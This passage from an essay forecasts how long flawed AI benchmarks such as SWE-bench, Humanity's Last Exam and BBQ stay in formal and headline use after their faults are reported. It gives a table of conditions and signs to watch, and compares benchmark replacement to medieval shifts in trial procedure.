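A replacement adopted in a hurry may also have serious faults. The order of 1219 left suspected murderers in prison with their guilt undecided. Jury trial required the defendant's consent, and for centuries defendants who refused could be pressed under heavy weights. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro five months before it published an audit of that benchmark's tests. When it withdrew the recommendation, it named no other replacement. That was probably wise, but it left developers to choose for themselves.

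### Forecasts for flawed benchmarks

Forecasts of how long a benchmark will last should start from the lags of other benchmarks. Those lags come from only six benchmarks, three of them versions of SWE-bench, so the forecasts below are best guesses. Forecasts should also distinguish headline use, in which a developer puts the score in a product announcement, from any use, which includes research, purchasing and private checks.

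Formal retirement is the easiest outcome to estimate. Owners or sponsors retired three of the six benchmarks within five months, and nobody has retired the other three after 17, 30 and 36 months. The usual statistical method for unfinished cases puts the chance of formal retirement at 50 per cent within five months, with no increase over the next two and a half years. If the versions of SWE-bench count as one case, the chance falls to 25 per cent. A benchmark that isn't retired soon after its flaws are reported may never be retired.

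Headline use is harder to predict because none of the six tests has a firm end date, so the figures only cover how long use has lasted so far. The table applies these figures to an imaginary benchmark whose flaws critics first expose in December 2026.

| Condition | Forecast | Basis | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models still have clearly different scores | A leading developer still headlines the test in April 2028 | 16 months so far for Humanity's Last Exam | The gap between the first and fifth models |
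| The best scores have bunched near the ceiling | Some developers drop it within months, but at least one still headlines it in April 2027 | Four months between OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's June score | Independent evaluators archive the test or remove it from their rankings |
| A prominent sponsor audits its own test and finds serious faults | The sponsor withdraws its support by May 2027 | Lags of zero to five months for versions of SWE-bench | A public notice with reasons and a date |
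| No owner or sponsor responds | Nobody has formally retired the test by December 2029 | 36 months so far for the bias test BBQ | No warning on the benchmark's own page |

Akhtar and colleagues use the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models in their saturation index. This gap is the best early sign for headline use, because anyone can calculate it from published scores before a developer announces a decision.

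In all four cases, some use will probably continue for at least two years, because copies of the questions will still be online and engineers can compare versions of a model even on a flawed test. Signs of continued use would include new research papers that report the score and new results on independent evaluators' pages. BBQ was still in a leading developer's launch report at least 26 months after researchers had questioned it, and less visible uses usually continue after a benchmark disappears from launch reports.

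If developers adopt a replacement benchmark before anyone has published a task-by-task audit of it, someone will probably report serious faults within about 18 months. OpenAI took that long to publish its case against SWE-bench Verified, and a detailed public warning about SWE-bench Pro appeared the day after OpenAI recommended it. The risk is lower if independent reviewers have checked for both tests that reject good answers and tests that accept bad ones.

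Humanity's Last Exam will be an early test of these forecasts. If leading developers all stop reporting it in early 2027 while the best models' scores are still far apart, criticism matters more than the forecasts assume. If they keep reporting it after the scores have bunched together, the habit of comparing new models with old ones is stronger than the SWE-bench cases suggest.

A law that named a benchmark would be the closest match to trial by battle, because only an amendment could remove the benchmark. None of the measured AI lags involves such a law, so there is no good basis for estimating how long such a benchmark would last. The signs to watch would be whether a binding rule names a benchmark and how the rule's text can be changed.
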